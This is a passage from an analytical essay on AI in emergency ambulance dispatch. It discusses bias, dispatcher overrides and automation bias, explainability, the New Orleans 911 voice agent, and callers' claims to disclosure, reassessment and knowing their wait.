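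Police calls differ from medical ones because a police dispatcher has to judge a suspect as well as a victim. But Guey and colleagues also cite several studies of emergency-department cases in which language models rated severity differently depending on the patient's race, sex or housing status. Ambiguity is also normal in medical dispatch. Most callers do not report an obvious catastrophe, and a ranking is supposed to separate the patients in the middle of the queue.

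### Are dispatchers any fairer?

This evidence does not show that callers were better off with dispatchers alone. Human bias is harder to measure, because a dispatcher on duty never takes two calls that differ only in the caller's accent. Most of the research Guey and colleagues cite is again about policing, where several studies have documented racial and socioeconomic bias in dispatch. Gillooly, one of these researchers, found in 2022 that call-takers differ considerably in how much risk they see in the same type of call, and that their judgement affects how officers see the situation on arrival. Simpson and Orosco compared call-takers' classifications of 515,155 police calls with what officers found. The call-takers correctly classified 93 per cent of the incidents in progress and 83 per cent of the others, so, like the language models, they had more trouble with calls in which less was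 certain.

The evidence on medical calls is mostly about how misunderstandings arise. In Denmark, *Help seeking and barriers to emergency care* (2026) examines recordings of cardiac-arrest calls from residents of public housing to see whether class and ethnic background affect how they communicate with the service. Studying selected calls closely can show what goes wrong in them, but not how often it happens across a city.

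Human bias can also carry over into a model trained to imitate dispatchers. Training it on patient outcomes instead avoids part of this problem, but the model still depends on the dispatcher's notes. If the dispatcher understands only half of what a caller says, the notes will be missing symptoms and the risk score may be too low, which adjusting the model's weights can't fix.

A fair comparison therefore needs the dispatchers' errors in each group as well as the software's. In the invented example, the software missed 10 emergencies among fluent callers and 20 among the others. Suppose the dispatchers would have missed 20 and 30. The software then catches 10 more emergencies in each group, so neither group has a reason to prefer the old system, even though the ratio of missed emergencies between them has risen from 1.5 to 2. If the dispatchers would instead have missed 16 in each group,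 the software still misses fewer in total, 30 against 32, but it catches 6 more emergencies among fluent callers and misses 4 more among the others. Neither the Danish nor the Swedish trial reported its results by language, so a service cannot tell from them which of these cases it would face.

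## Is the dispatcher or clinician still free to decide?

Services that trust software to rank patients usually still let a dispatcher overrule it. But professional autonomy requires the knowledge and time to judge a case as well as the authority to do so. If a dispatcher has eight seconds to cancel an automatic assignment, has not heard the call and cannot see where the other ambulances are, she is allowed to cancel it but has no basis for deciding whether she should. Staff in the London ambulance control room were in a similar position in 1992. A dispatcher who accepts the software's advice all day can still have autonomy, as long as she would have noticed a reason to refuse it.

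The usual argument for this autonomy is that it protects patients, because a person who can judge the case will catch mistakes that come from following a general rule. If so, autonomy is a means to good care, and it should give way wherever patients would do better without it.

Another argument is that professionals who have trained for years to assess sick people lose some of their integrity when they have to carry out decisions they believe are wrong, even if patients fare no worse. Hou and colleagues interviewed 25 American emergency clinicians, 11 of whom feared losing autonomy and control. One paramedic said AI would take the thinking out of the work and leave crews as "bodies that move other bodies around".

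When the two arguments conflict, the patients' interest should come first. An ambulance service exists for patients, and a dispatcher's wish to act on her own judgement cannot justify a queue that serves them worse. But her integrity still matters, so her employer should listen to her objections and should not call a decision hers when she had no real chance to make it.

### What the British GPs objected to

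Clinicians also object to AI in dispatch for reasons unrelated to their own autonomy. The doctors in Pulse's *GPs raise concerns about AI prioritisation for ambulance callouts* were responding to a plan by the Sussex integrated care board, the NHS body that plans and pays for local health services. The board wanted ambulance services to use AI and analytics "to only send a crew when required". SECAmb, the county's ambulance service, told Pulse that it did not have this approach in place and was in the very early stages of exploring AI. The plan also differs from SECAmb's Auto Dispatch, which chooses a vehicle for a call but does not decide whether the patient needs one.

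Julius Parker, who heads the committees that represent GPs in Surrey and Sussex, feared that sick people would meet a "computer says no" response. He also called AI a false dawn when the real problem was too few staff and too little infrastructure. He made both objections on behalf of patients and did not complain that doctors or dispatchers would lose authority. The second objection would apply equally to human dispatchers ordered to send fewer crews.

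A GP commented below the article in January 2026 that when he had a stroke, he told the call handler he was a doctor but was still denied an ambulance under the established algorithm. The story is unverified, but if it is accurate, the call handler either could not depart from an ordinary script or was afraid to.

### How permission becomes empty

Dispatchers in Oslo, who were also not using AI, describe that kind of pressure. For *Factors affecting emergency medical dispatchers decision making in stroke calls*, Jamtli, Svendsen and colleagues (2024) interviewed 15 of them, nearly all nurses. The dispatchers' protocol lists symptoms from the most to the least acute and is supposed to leave room for professional judgement. Many of them nevertheless followed it strictly, even when they thought the patient didn't need an ambulance. They had learned in training that they should expect complaints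 and that following the protocol would protect them. One called the protocol a "lifeline", and another recalled a supervisor saying that nobody gets credit for not sending an ambulance.

Fear of blame can stop a dispatcher from overriding the software even when she is allowed to. The effect can be calculated in the same way as the threshold for nurse-line alerts. If the service blames a mistaken override four times as heavily as a mistaken acceptance, a dispatcher who wants to protect herself should wait until she is 80 per cent sure that the software is wrong. Patients would want her to override it whenever she is more than 50 per cent sure, if both mistakes are equally bad for them.

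Fear of liability might also lead clinicians to reject good advice from an AI. In Hou and colleagues' study, nine clinicians worried about liability when AI contributes to harm, and one expected to be held liable for following a wrong recommendation. These clinicians were mostly imagining future systems, and they worked on ambulances rather than in control rooms, so their answers are better evidence of what staff fear than of how dispatchers behave.

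Performance targets leave dispatchers less time to use their judgement. Norwegian rules require services to answer 90 per cent of emergency calls within ten seconds. The Oslo dispatchers said that this target and a heavy workload made them cut calls short, skip questions about medical history and decide without asking a colleague. In an earlier study at the same centre, dispatchers had spent a median of 55 seconds assessing the strokes they missed. Haste may have caused some of those misses, but dispatchers may also have ended some assessments early because the caller described symptoms that sounded harmless.

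The evidence on how time pressure affects people's use of AI advice comes from other kinds of work. Hou and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied more on AI suggestions when they had little time to study the problem before seeing them, and followed them less blindly when they had enough time afterwards. If this holds in control rooms, a dispatcher should form her own view before the software displays its answer, which is often impossible when prompts appear during a call.

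Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without checking it enough, is hard to identify. In the Swedish MADLAD trial, following the risk score was usually sensible because it performed better than the dispatchers, though their readiness to follow it even when its colour signalled low confidence looks uncritical. To demonstrate automation bias, researchers would have to count the cases in which a dispatcher would have chosen correctly alone but chose wrongly because of the score. The trial did not record what each dispatcher would have chosen before seeing the score.

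In Copenhagen the dispatchers had the opposite problem and made little use of the cardiac-arrest alerts. Both groups were free to refuse the advice, but they received it in different circumstances. Swedish dispatchers asked for the comparison themselves and then talked to the nurses. The Danish alert appeared while the dispatcher was questioning a caller whose relative might be dying.

Too many alerts are unlikely to explain the Danish result. Over 16 months, the computer assigned 2,581 alerts to the group that saw them, or about five a day across a centre that takes some 130,000 calls a year. Only about one in five was a real arrest, so an individual dispatcher would have seen very few correct alerts from which to learn that the model's alerts were worth acting on. Even the false alerts were mostly plausible. Blomberg and colleagues report that dispatchers sent the full cardiac-arrest response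 in about two thirds of the false alerts, counting both groups, presumably because other grave conditions need the same vehicles.

Skill is the hardest of these to assess, because neither trial measured whether dispatchers became worse at working alone. Nine of the American clinicians raised concerns about over-reliance and loss of skill, especially among newer colleagues. Several also said that they fall back on their training under stress, which would make a lack of practice most dangerous when the software fails. Research on automation partly supports this concern, because people who monitor a system notice its failures more slowly than people who do the task themselves. But the work Hou and colleagues cite for this is about partly automated driving, so applying it to dispatch is an extrapolation.

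Dispatchers' skills need maintaining even without AI. The Oslo dispatchers rarely learned what had been wrong with a patient, and their annual review of recorded calls had lapsed because everyone was too busy. One said that without feedback you keep doing things as you always have. Software that reported patients' outcomes to dispatchers might improve their judgement, even if software that only issued recommendations weakened it.

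### What the Welsh dispatchers know

Whether these pressures matter for patients depends on what a dispatcher could contribute if she had the time and confidence. *Situated Action in Pre-Hospital Critical Care Dispatch* (Wilson, Roach and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed account. It describes a desk in Cwmbran that sends specialist teams, by helicopter or car, to give intensive care at the scene anywhere in Wales. A critical care clinician and an experienced allocator staff the desk together. A researcher spent more than 50 hours there and about as long again in meetings and discussions with staff. The desk used no AI, and the study aimed to find out where AI might help before anyone built it.

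The Welsh control centre receives nearly 2,000 emergency calls a day, and the desk sends a team to about 15. The pair at the desk first decide which calls to open, based on a single line of text about each, and they open more than half. They then decide which of those to investigate by listening in or ringing the scene, and finally whether to send a team. In a busy period the list can contain 250 calls, of which fewer than 50 fit on the screen. Neither person can watch it continuously because both are also coordinating teams in the field.

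Dispatchers manage their work by talking to each other, about 22 times an hour on average. Most often they exchange news about the overall situation, such as which team will soon be free. In one busy hour that was observed, they exchanged 24 such messages, 20 of them unrequested. Much of what they share exists only in their heads or on paper, so a model working from the call system would not have it. This includes which team started the shift with faulty equipment, which hospital is short of space, and when an ambulance crew's skills differ from those on the official list.

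Clinicians also draw information out of callers. When a child is choking and the clinician hears a baby crying in the background, she asks whether that is the patient, since a child who can cry can breathe. After a road accident, she may ask how far the cyclist was thrown. The codes on the list can also mislead. If someone falls and a heavy object lands on them, the call-taker may code the call as a fall, and the scripted questions will then be about the height of the fall and not the crushing. A person listening to the call can notice this mistake, but a model given only the code would repeat it.

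The staff strongly agreed that any AI should help only with early sorting. They thought human oversight of a suggested dispatch would be meaningful only if the person had reviewed the information the desk had received from the scene. At a minimum, the system would have to show the reasons for its suggestion and who supplied each piece of information, because a paramedic's description counts for more than a passer-by's.

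The researcher directly observed how much staff rely on knowledge that is in no database, which would limit any model. The belief that software could never ask a useful follow-up question is weaker evidence, because it is a prediction by people who had not used such software. Voice agents already question callers on non-emergency lines, and a service could give a future system access to the audio. Human help can also fail. Call-takers elsewhere in the building could once flag calls for the desk, but they flagged so many wrong ones and missed so many they should have flagged that managers removed the function.

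### Does overriding a more accurate model cost lives?

Whether overrides put patients at risk depends on who does better in the cases where a dispatcher overrides the model. A model can make better choices than dispatchers on average and still do worse in those cases. The overall average would be the right comparison if dispatchers were to make every choice alone, but nobody proposes that.

Suppose a model chooses between two patients 1,000 times and picks the sicker one 700 times, while dispatchers working alone would do so 600 times. The dispatchers then see the model's choices and override 100 of them. With only two patients, and ignoring ties, an override helps if the model was wrong and does harm if it was right.

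| What the dispatchers do | Model wrong among the 100 overridden choices | Correct choices in all |
|---|---|---|
| Never override | – | 700 |
| Override 100 choices at random | 30 | 660 |
| Override 100 choices for good reasons | 60 | 720 |

Dispatchers who are worse than the model overall can therefore still improve on it, as long as the model is wrong in more than half of the cases where they overrule it. The Welsh desk suggests how they could do this. A clinician who knows that the nearest team's ventilator is broken can improve on the model by noticing the few cases in which that matters, even if she is no better than the model at predicting illness.

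Dispatchers may, however, override for bad reasons as often as good ones, and the only trial that allows a check supports this concern. In MADLAD, dispatchers departed from the score in about 126 of 660 situations, and in those the score would have been right about 20 percentage points more often. A rough calculation can estimate both success rates if we assume that every situation involved two patients and that ties, which counted as correct for either choice, were equally common throughout. The two rates in the overridden situations must then add up to about 111 per cent. With a gap of 20 points, the score was right about 66 per cent of the time and the dispatchers about 46 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for choosing at random. The assumptions are too crude and the numbers too small to conclude that overriding was worse than choosing at random, but there is no sign that it was better.

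*Predictors of recognition of out of hospital cardiac arrest*, a study of English call handlers, also found that in a small proportion of calls the handler did not treat the call as a cardiac arrest even though the caller described signs of one. It concludes that stricter adherence to the protocol might help. The 22 arrests that Danish dispatchers missed despite an alert are further examples of judgement that caused delay.

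However, the Swedish trial by Spangler and colleagues excluded situations where the decision depended on something other than medical risk, such as when healthcare staff were already with a patient. Dispatchers are most likely to have information missing from the score in those situations, so the trial left out many of the best reasons for an override. It also judged dispatchers' choices by the patients' vital signs. If a dispatcher sent the first ambulance to a woman in agony with a normal pulse, and the other patient's vital signs were slightly worse, the choice counted as a mistake. The trial is therefore good evidence against overriding the score on a hunch about who is sicker, but it has little bearing on overrides based on other information.

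A better study would have the dispatcher enter her own choice before she sees the model's, then record her final choice and a brief reason for any override. Researchers could count how often the model's choice led her to correct a mistake and how often it led her to make one, which would measure automation bias directly. They could also compare overrides based on outside information with those based on a general impression. To distinguish a 60 per cent success rate from a 50 per cent one, they would need roughly 190 overrides. At the Swedish override rate, that would take about 1,000 situations with the score displayed. MADLAD collected 660 in almost four years, so several regions would have to take part.

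They would also have to agree on what counts as a correct choice, and Wilson and colleagues explain why this is difficult in critical care. The records show whether a team gave specialist treatment, but a patient who dies before the team can treat him is recorded as having received none, just like a patient who never needed the team. The same may be true of a patient who needed a specialist only to monitor him on the journey. The records contain even less information about patients to whom the desk should have sent a team but did not. The right choice also depends on how busy the desk is, because time spent on one call is taken from another.

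The researchers suggest asking clinicians each shift for feedback on a small sample of calls where they and the model disagreed. This is practical, but clinicians would be judging their own decisions. A service could reduce the problem by sending the cases to outside reviewers who don't know which choice was the model's. The reviewers would need all the information the dispatcher had at the time, including that the ventilator was broken.

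### Can an explanation help someone with seconds to act?

Explanations are a common remedy for both blind trust and blind refusal, but the Danish alert gave none. It appeared prominently on the main screen, and the dispatcher could either ignore it or immediately send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?*, argues that without an explanation, users can only choose whether to rely on the system. She thinks the lack of an explanation may have contributed to the dispatchers' reluctance, along with poor training, lack of trust and the false alerts. But she notes that no study has investigated why they ignored the alerts.

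Acting on every alert would have saved an average of only 20 seconds in the calls in which dispatchers eventually recognised the arrest, and a dispatcher who spent those 20 seconds reading the model's explanation would have lost that gain. An explanation could still have helped in the 22 calls in which dispatchers never recognised the arrest, but only if it convinced them in those calls and not in the much larger number of false alerts.

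It is also uncertain what the explanation would have contained. Neural networks like the Danish one do not produce reasons that a person can read. Developers often add a second, simpler model to estimate which parts of the input mattered most, but the estimate may be inaccurate. In a study Hildt describes, three networks classified brain scans for signs of Alzheimer's disease, each with an accuracy above 82 per cent, but the same explanation method highlighted partly different brain regions for each network. For an emergency call, the explanation might be a few highlighted words. If they looked convincing, the dispatcher might trust a false alert more than she should.

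Some of those words could be the dispatcher's own. According to *To explain or not to explain?*, which uses the Danish system as its example, the software analyses her questions as well as the caller's answers. If it raised the alarm partly because she had asked whether the man was breathing, the explanation would present her own suspicion as if it were new evidence.

The alert would probably be more useful if it suggested what to check. It could prompt the dispatcher to ask the caller to watch the patient's chest and say whether it is rising normally. The answer would give her new evidence that she can judge without knowing anything about the model. If the question takes ten seconds and fewer than one alert in five is real, the service spends about a minute of questioning for each real arrest, which is a small burden compared with sending a doctor to every false alarm. Nobody has tested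 this version against the Danish one, so its advantage is a reasonable guess.

The Welsh staff had a similar preference. They said a colleague could justify a judgement in a few words and answer a challenge at once, whereas they expected software to be wordy and hard to question. They were also horrified by the idea of a program scrolling their screen to show its evidence while they were reading something else.

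Longer explanations make more sense when there is more time to decide, as there was in MADLAD. Dispatchers in that trial could click on the mark for more information about the risk assessment, but the trial did not test whether this improved their choices. Explanations can also help after the shift, when a supervisor wants to know why the software keeps ranking a certain kind of patient too low.

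### When an override is real

A dispatcher is really free to override software only if she has information that could change her mind. She needs to see what the software has recommended or done, and to know roughly how often it is wrong and what it leaves out. She also needs a source of information independent of the software, such as the caller's voice, a colleague or the crew at the scene. By this standard, Seattle's dispatchers are only partly free. They hear the caller, but the city cannot tell them how earlier callers fared on the nurse line.

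The dispatcher must also have time to act before the harm is done. With automatic allocation, the ambulance is already moving, so she needs to be able to recall it without losing much time, and there must be another vehicle to send. If the only alternative is to leave the patient without an ambulance, an override button gives her no useful choice. The service should also allow for the seconds she spends checking when it measures her response times.

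A dispatcher must not be worse off for disagreeing with the system than for agreeing with it. If managers investigate bad outcomes only when staff have overridden the system, staff will soon accept all its recommendations. The service should review samples of both overrides and acceptances, and judge each decision by what the dispatcher knew at the time. It needs to record overrides to learn from them, but two of the American clinicians already feared that AI would become a means of surveillance. Hou and colleagues recommend using such reviews for learning rather than surveillance and letting clinicians control how their data are shared, which seems wise.

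Finally, she needs to stay good enough at the work to recognise a mistake. The Welsh clinicians spend most of their shifts treating patients and regularly discuss cases that turned out differently from what they expected. Most dispatchers have no such rotation, but a service could give them practice on recorded calls with the software switched off and tell them afterwards what was wrong with the patient. Managers could also test the override by including some calls in which the software's recommendation was wrong, then checking how many dispatchers noticed and how many of those were willing to reject it.

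## What can a caller claim in the name of autonomy?

A dispatcher can often overrule the software, but the patients it ranks usually do not know it exists, and nobody has asked them whether they agree to its use. Lim and colleagues reviewed 33 papers on emergency AI and found that 15 raised patient consent or autonomy, while 29 raised explainability. These figures count mentions, and the papers' ethical analysis was mostly superficial.

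### Does an automated ranking need consent?

The argument for consent is that autonomy requires a patient's consent to anything that significantly affects her care, and that automated ranking significantly affects it. If both premises are true, a service may not rank her by software unless she agrees. *Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care* (2024) comes close to this view for medicine in general. It argues that patients should decide whether and how advanced AI enters their care, and that relying on accuracy alone may replace the doctor's paternalism with a machine's.

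The second premise is plausible, since showing dispatchers the risk score in the Swedish MADLAD trial changed which patient came first in roughly a quarter of situations. But a dispatcher who ranks patients without software affects their care just as much. If the argument is sound, she also needs patients' consent to rank them, and hardly anyone believes that she does.

The first premise is too broad. A hospital's night roster can significantly affect a patient's care, and so can its decision not to buy a second scanner, but neither needs her consent. According to *High-reward, high-risk technologies?* (2025), many Western legal systems require consent for medical examinations, treatments and interventions. The paper traces this requirement to autonomy and the integrity of the person. A nurse who injects a patient against her will wrongs her even if the drug helps. But sending an ambulance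 to someone else first does nothing to the patient's body, even if the decision turns out badly for her.

A defender of the argument could reply that software is different because nobody can explain how it reached its ranking. In 2020, *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* found no ethical consensus on whether informed consent requires doctors to disclose their use of an opaque algorithm. Lim and colleagues list Prince and Lim's *Black-Box AI and Patient Autonomy* (2025) among the works arguing that AI can be ethical without being explainable. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* records one argument on that side, that informed consent never required patients to understand how a treatment works, only its risks and benefits. For example, most people who agree to a general anaesthetic could not say how it works.

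That seems right, and it is another reason for a service to publish how often its ranking is wrong, and for whom. Opacity makes mistakes harder to find, but the remedy is to audit the software, because a caller's consent would not reveal errors.

Medicine also has an emergency exception to consent, which lets clinicians treat a patient who cannot decide for herself if waiting until she can would endanger her. Lim and colleagues add that patients may be too panicked to decide and staff too rushed to explain, so treating without consent need not violate autonomy. The exception fits a man in cardiac arrest but not most of the people whom software makes wait, because a caller whom the service judges safe to wait two hours is usually awake and able to answer a question. If ranking did need consent, the exception would excuse a service from asking the sickest patients but not the others.

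Asking patients afterwards would not help, because their answer could not change where the ambulance had gone. Patients in the Swedish trial could decline to take part later, but this only removed them from the analysis.

The better objection is that a place in a queue is a share of something other people also need. Suppose A and B are waiting for the only free ambulance, and each may veto any order that puts the other first. Each vetoes one of the two possible orders, so neither gets the ambulance. With 50 patients the result is the same, since every order puts somebody last. Patients had no such veto when dispatchers ranked them by hand, so the software has not taken one away.

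This defeats the demand for consent, but people without a veto can still have claims. An applicant for public housing cannot veto the allocation, but she can expect the housing office to explain how it allocates homes, use her real income, and reconsider her case if she loses her job. A caller has similar claims, partly because fairness requires them and partly because she still has decisions of her own to make while she waits.

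### Being told that software is involved

In New Orleans, some 911 callers first speak to a machine. The Orleans Parish Communication District, which runs the city's emergency line, describes the system in *No, New Orleans 911 is NOT replacing humans with AI* (2026). The voice agent, in use since autumn 2023, takes a call only if every operator is busy and the call comes from within 200 metres of a crash already reported. It tells the caller she has reached New Orleans 911 and asks whether she is calling about that crash. Any answer except yes sends her back to the queue for a human. If she says yes, the agent tells her that the district knows about the crash and that she may hang up unless she was involved or has something to add.

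The district uses the agent because each crash brings in 20 or more calls, its director, Karl Fasold, told a local radio station in Audacy's *New Orleans 911 using AI to handle some calls*. Someone ringing about a heart attack could be stuck behind them. Fasold estimates that the agent saves at least two hours of call-takers' time a day, in a centre about 40 per cent short of full staffing, according to *New Orleans Is Latest to Answer Nonemergency Calls With AI* (2026), a Times-Picayune report republished by Government Technology. The same report says that callers "are not explicitly told" they are speaking to an AI system, though the voice is obviously not human.

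Government Technology reports that anyone who calls from near a live crash goes straight to the agent, but OPCD says this happens only when no operator is free. If OPCD is right, the heart-attack caller would have been waiting anyway and loses little by answering one question, provided that she keeps her place in the queue. If Government Technology is right, she could be sent to the agent even when an operator is free.

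The agent also answered the first two calls about the terrorist attack on Bourbon Street before passing them to a person. For about 20 seconds the incident was classed as a hit-and-run. The agent needs an earlier crash report to take a call, so it is hard to see how it could have taken the first ones unless there had been another crash nearby. It is unclear from the report whether the agent caused the wrong classification or whether it delayed anyone's response.

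A caller can argue that the district owes her an explicit statement that the agent is automated. The bioethicist Holm (2024) lists, as a minimum, a patient's right to know that AI has played a part in her care, and how. A caller also has practical reasons to want to know. She may speak more plainly to a machine, and if it misunderstands her, she will know that she needs to reach a person rather than argue with it. If the agent takes 120 calls a day and needs two seconds to say that it is automated, the statement adds only four minutes a day, none of which comes out of a call-taker's time.

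Not informing residents about the agent also caused problems. In August 2026, the Shreveport Times wrongly reported that AI would answer New Orleans' 911 calls instead of humans, and national outlets repeated the story. Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026) reports that worried residents called council members and the mayor's office. Fasold told Axios that he would use AI freely on the non-emergency line, where a mistake is "not a tragedy, it's an inconvenience". The district does not plan to announce when that use starts. Clearer notice might not have prevented the false story, but residents who already knew what the agent did would have had less reason to believe it.

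The best objection to disclosure is that it is pointless, or even harmful, when the listener has no choice. An unsigned article on ComplianceHub, a compliance website, argues that a caller in crisis can't weigh a notice, has no other number to ring, and loses seconds while it plays. At Copenhagen's volume of about 130,000 calls a year, a five-second announcement would take about 180 hours in total and would delay help for some patients who are not breathing. The article concludes that a public decision made in advance has to replace the individual's consent.

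This argument is persuasive for software that analyses a call or ranks a patient in the background, as happened in Seattle without callers' knowledge. It is much less persuasive for a voice agent, which is already talking to the caller. In New Orleans the caller even has a choice, since anything other than "yes" connects her to a human, and the agent could tell her so.

For background software, Waitzman and Abramowitz recommend informing people at other times, through public campaigns, general notices when people enter the system, conversations with families when there is time, and disclosure after the event when there was not. A text message the next day could explain that software had helped set the priority and give a number for questions, without disadvantaging other callers.

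A service may then treat its notice to callers as permission to use the system. Spector-Bagdady and London (2025) name this worry in the title of their paper, *Disclosure as absolution in medicine*. Telling callers that a system often misses emergencies among people with strong accents would not make the system acceptable to use.

### Refusing the nurse line

Diverting a caller to a nurse replaces the service she asked for with another, usually based on a short conversation. She may refuse the nurse's advice, as she may a doctor's, and she may know something that makes her doubt the transfer, for instance that she needed surgery the last time she felt like this. But refusing the nurse doesn't entitle her to an ambulance, just as refusing physiotherapy doesn't entitle a patient to an operation.

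A workable claim is that a caller who declines transfer to the nurse line should stay in the ambulance queue at the priority her condition warrants, and that a clinician should review her case before the service decides to send nobody. Suppose a service offers the nurse line to 100 callers a day and 20 decline. If all 20 eventually get an ambulance and each job occupies a crew for 90 minutes, refusals use 30 crew-hours a day, or two and a half 12-hour shifts. The clinician's review should reduce those hours but will not eliminate them, so other patients will wait longer.

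It also seems unfair to honour refusals without telling callers they can refuse, because the people most likely to refuse are confident, fluent and used to getting their way, and they would get more ambulances. To avoid this, dispatchers would have to offer everyone the choice in the same words, which would increase refusals and costs. The alternative, letting nobody refuse, would be defensible if the service could show that the people it diverts do as well as those it sends crews to, and that it sends an ambulance promptly when the nurse asks for one. Without such evidence, the caller's refusal is one of the few checks on a mistaken transfer.

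### Correcting the record and being reassessed

A priority rule ranks patients by their condition, but the software ranks them by their recorded condition. If the call-taker typed "fall" when a wardrobe had fallen on the patient, or if the patient was recorded as alert at noon but is drowsy at one, the rule implies that his place in the queue is wrong. He is therefore not seeking an exception when he asks the service to correct the record. *Epistemic (in)justice, social identity and the Black Box problem in patient care* gives another reason to take such requests seriously. It argues that failing to treat patients as credible sources of knowledge about their own health is a form of testimonial injustice, which wrongs them as people who know things.

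The staff time needed to check on waiting patients depends on who starts the conversation. With 60 patients waiting, a two-minute check on each every half-hour would take 120 minutes, the full-time work of four people. If the service instead asks patients to ring back when something changes, and one in ten does so in any half-hour, the calls take 12 minutes. Relying on patients to ring back fails those who are alone and getting too ill to use the telephone, so a service needs to identify them at the start and check on them itself.

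The obvious difficulty is that callers can exaggerate. A patient who has waited three hours may have worked out that "chest pain" brings an ambulance faster than "back pain". If the service upgrades everyone who rings back, honest and stoical patients wait longer, but if it ignores all these calls, it misses patients who are deteriorating. It can instead ask each caller specific questions. Suppose 100 waiting patients report that they are worse and 10 of them are now in danger. Two minutes of questions for each would take 200 minutes, a modest amount of time for a chance to find the 10. Some of the others will still lie successfully, but they could have done that in the first call.

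Reassessment should be able to move a patient down the queue as well as up. A man whose pain has eased no longer needs the place he was given, and the people behind him have a claim on it. But if he learns that he can only lose his place by calling back, he will stop reporting. It may be wiser for the service to lower priorities through its own checks and use patients' calls mainly to raise them, even though this makes the queue slightly less accurate.

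### Knowing the wait

A caller can claim to be told how long an ambulance is likely to take. If she hears only "help is on its way", she may wait two hours when a neighbour could have driven her to hospital. This claim comes closest to autonomy in its ordinary sense, because it concerns her own choice and takes nothing from other patients. It may also help them, since each patient who safely takes a taxi leaves a crew free.

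The wait is harder to estimate than it looks because more urgent callers can join the queue ahead of a patient. Suppose she has *n* patients ahead of her, *c* crews become free each hour, and *u* callers join ahead of her each hour. The number ahead falls by *c* − *u* an hour, so she should expect to wait about *n*/(*c* − *u*) hours. With six patients ahead and six crews an hour, an estimate that ignores new callers is one hour. If four callers join ahead of her each hour, the wait is three hours, and if five do, it is six. A small change in demand can double the wait of someone near the bottom of the queue, so the dispatcher should give a range and update it.

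Many of SECAmb's Category 4 patients wait far longer than the three-hour standard, so quoting it to callers would be worse than saying nothing. A family that plans around three hours may learn too late that it should have left immediately.

Some callers will also make a bad choice even when they know how long the wait is. A man having a stroke may decide that 40 minutes is too long and get his wife to drive, then deteriorate in the car with nobody to treat him. This is a serious objection to giving the wait by itself, but a weaker one if the dispatcher adds advice, such as "it may be two hours, and it's safe for a friend to drive you" or "it may be 40 minutes, but please don't travel by car". Withholding the wait from everyone to stop a few from driving would treat all callers as incompetent, and some who stay at home because they don't know the wait will also come to harm.

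### Four callers

A woman calls with severe pain in her side, which she recognises from an earlier kidney stone. She is lucid, so all four claims apply. She can explain her history even if the script has no place for it, decline the nurse line, and take a taxi if the wait is long. But pain makes it harder to choose well, and she may accept the nurse just to end the call. If she changes her mind half an hour later, the service should date her place in the ambulance queue from her first call. Otherwise she will lose 30 minutes that she did not know she was giving up. She can't claim priority on the grounds that she finds the pain unbearable, but she can object if the priority rule gives pain no weight.

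In the second case, a man finds his elderly neighbour unconscious on the stairs. The emergency exception exists for patients like her. Living next door gives him no authority to make decisions for her, so his agreement to a nurse line would not count as hers, and dispatchers should not treat it as a reason to hold back an ambulance. Telling him about the software doesn't inform her either, but the service can tell her afterwards. He can report facts, including that her breathing has changed, and the service owes it to her to listen to him. He also needs to know how long he will be alone with her.

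A caller who speaks the language poorly may have all of these rights and be unable to use any of them. She learns nothing from a notice she can't follow, and she may mistake an offer of the nurse line for a promise of help. A yes-or-no question from a machine is particularly risky, since people who don't understand a question often say yes. In New Orleans, saying yes could lead her to hang up. The district's safeguard works well for callers who give any other answer. To test it for callers who say yes by mistake, a service could have people with little English call about a different emergency near a simulated crash.

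Bringing in an interpreter delays both the caller who needs one and other callers. The service can avoid part of this delay by setting a provisional priority from what it has understood, then raising or lowering that priority once the interpreter joins. Treating gaps in her account as reassuring would put her at a disadvantage for no medical reason. Giving her the benefit of the doubt may seem to favour her over a fluent caller with the same symptoms, but the fluent caller's symptoms are probably recorded more completely.

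The fourth patient has a terminal illness and has refused resuscitation in advance. Unlike the others, she has a veto, because chest compressions are done to her body. The emergency exception does not override a refusal clinicians know about. If her heart stops and her refusal is on record, sending the four people SECAmb requires for a cardiac arrest would disregard her wishes and take a crew from somebody who wants one.

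A relative who tells a dispatcher "she doesn't want that" may be right, mistaken or, very rarely, dishonest, and the dispatcher can't see any document recording her refusal. Sending an unwanted crew is bad, but letting a woman die because of a refusal she never made is much worse. Unless the service can confirm the refusal, it should send the crew and let them check it at the scene.

Her refusal also applies to only one treatment. She may want an ambulance for a broken wrist, breathlessness or pain as much as anyone. If software took the refusal as a sign that she valued her life less, it would lower her place in every queue because of a decision about one treatment. A score that predicts death might make the opposite mistake and move her up for a rescue she has declined. Developers should therefore attach the refusal to the treatment it concerns and keep it out of the general risk score.

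### Can anyone demand a purely human ranking?

Some ethicists think patients should be able to refuse AI altogether. Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, discuss a right to be diagnosed only by physicians. They think the best justification for this right is that it protects citizens as political actors. People may reasonably worry about what AI will do to society, and refusing it lets them act on that worry, provided the worry meets standards of rationality and public reason. A 2025 commentary led by Ploug, described in the Royal Society of Medicine's *AI in healthcare needs patient centred regulation to avoid discrimination*, likewise calls for a right to give or withdraw consent to AI-generated diagnosis.

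This is attractive for diagnosis. If a woman refuses to let software read her scan and the doctor misses a tumour, the harm falls mostly on her. But in a queue, a caller's refusal affects other people. On the Swedish trial's figures, hiding the score led to about one more wrong choice in every 17 comparisons, and the patient who lost out might not have refused anything.

It is also unclear what a caller would get if she asked for a person to rank her instead of software. Suppose that software has ranked 20 other patients and a dispatcher places her among them by hand. Her position still depends on the software, because it ordered the others. To avoid this, the dispatcher would have to rank all 21 by hand, and she would have decided the method for the other 20. One of them might have preferred the software, perhaps because he distrusts the dispatcher's attitude to people with his accent.

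Whether to refuse AI in dispatch is therefore a matter for collective decision. Ploug and Holm's own justification also supports this, since a citizen with political objections to automated ranking can raise them with a council or in a public consultation, where success would change the system for everybody. She can do that only if she knows about the system, which is another reason for disclosure.

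Ploug and Holm themselves see weaknesses in a right to refuse. It lets patients avoid a biased system but not correct it, patients who refuse lose the system's benefits, and they may stop refusing as those benefits grow. Ploug and Holm prefer a right to a second opinion, which might come from another, independent AI. Patients can currently get second opinions only for non-urgent treatment, because a second physician needs time to study the case. A second model could score a caller almost instantly, so second opinions may be practical even in dispatch.

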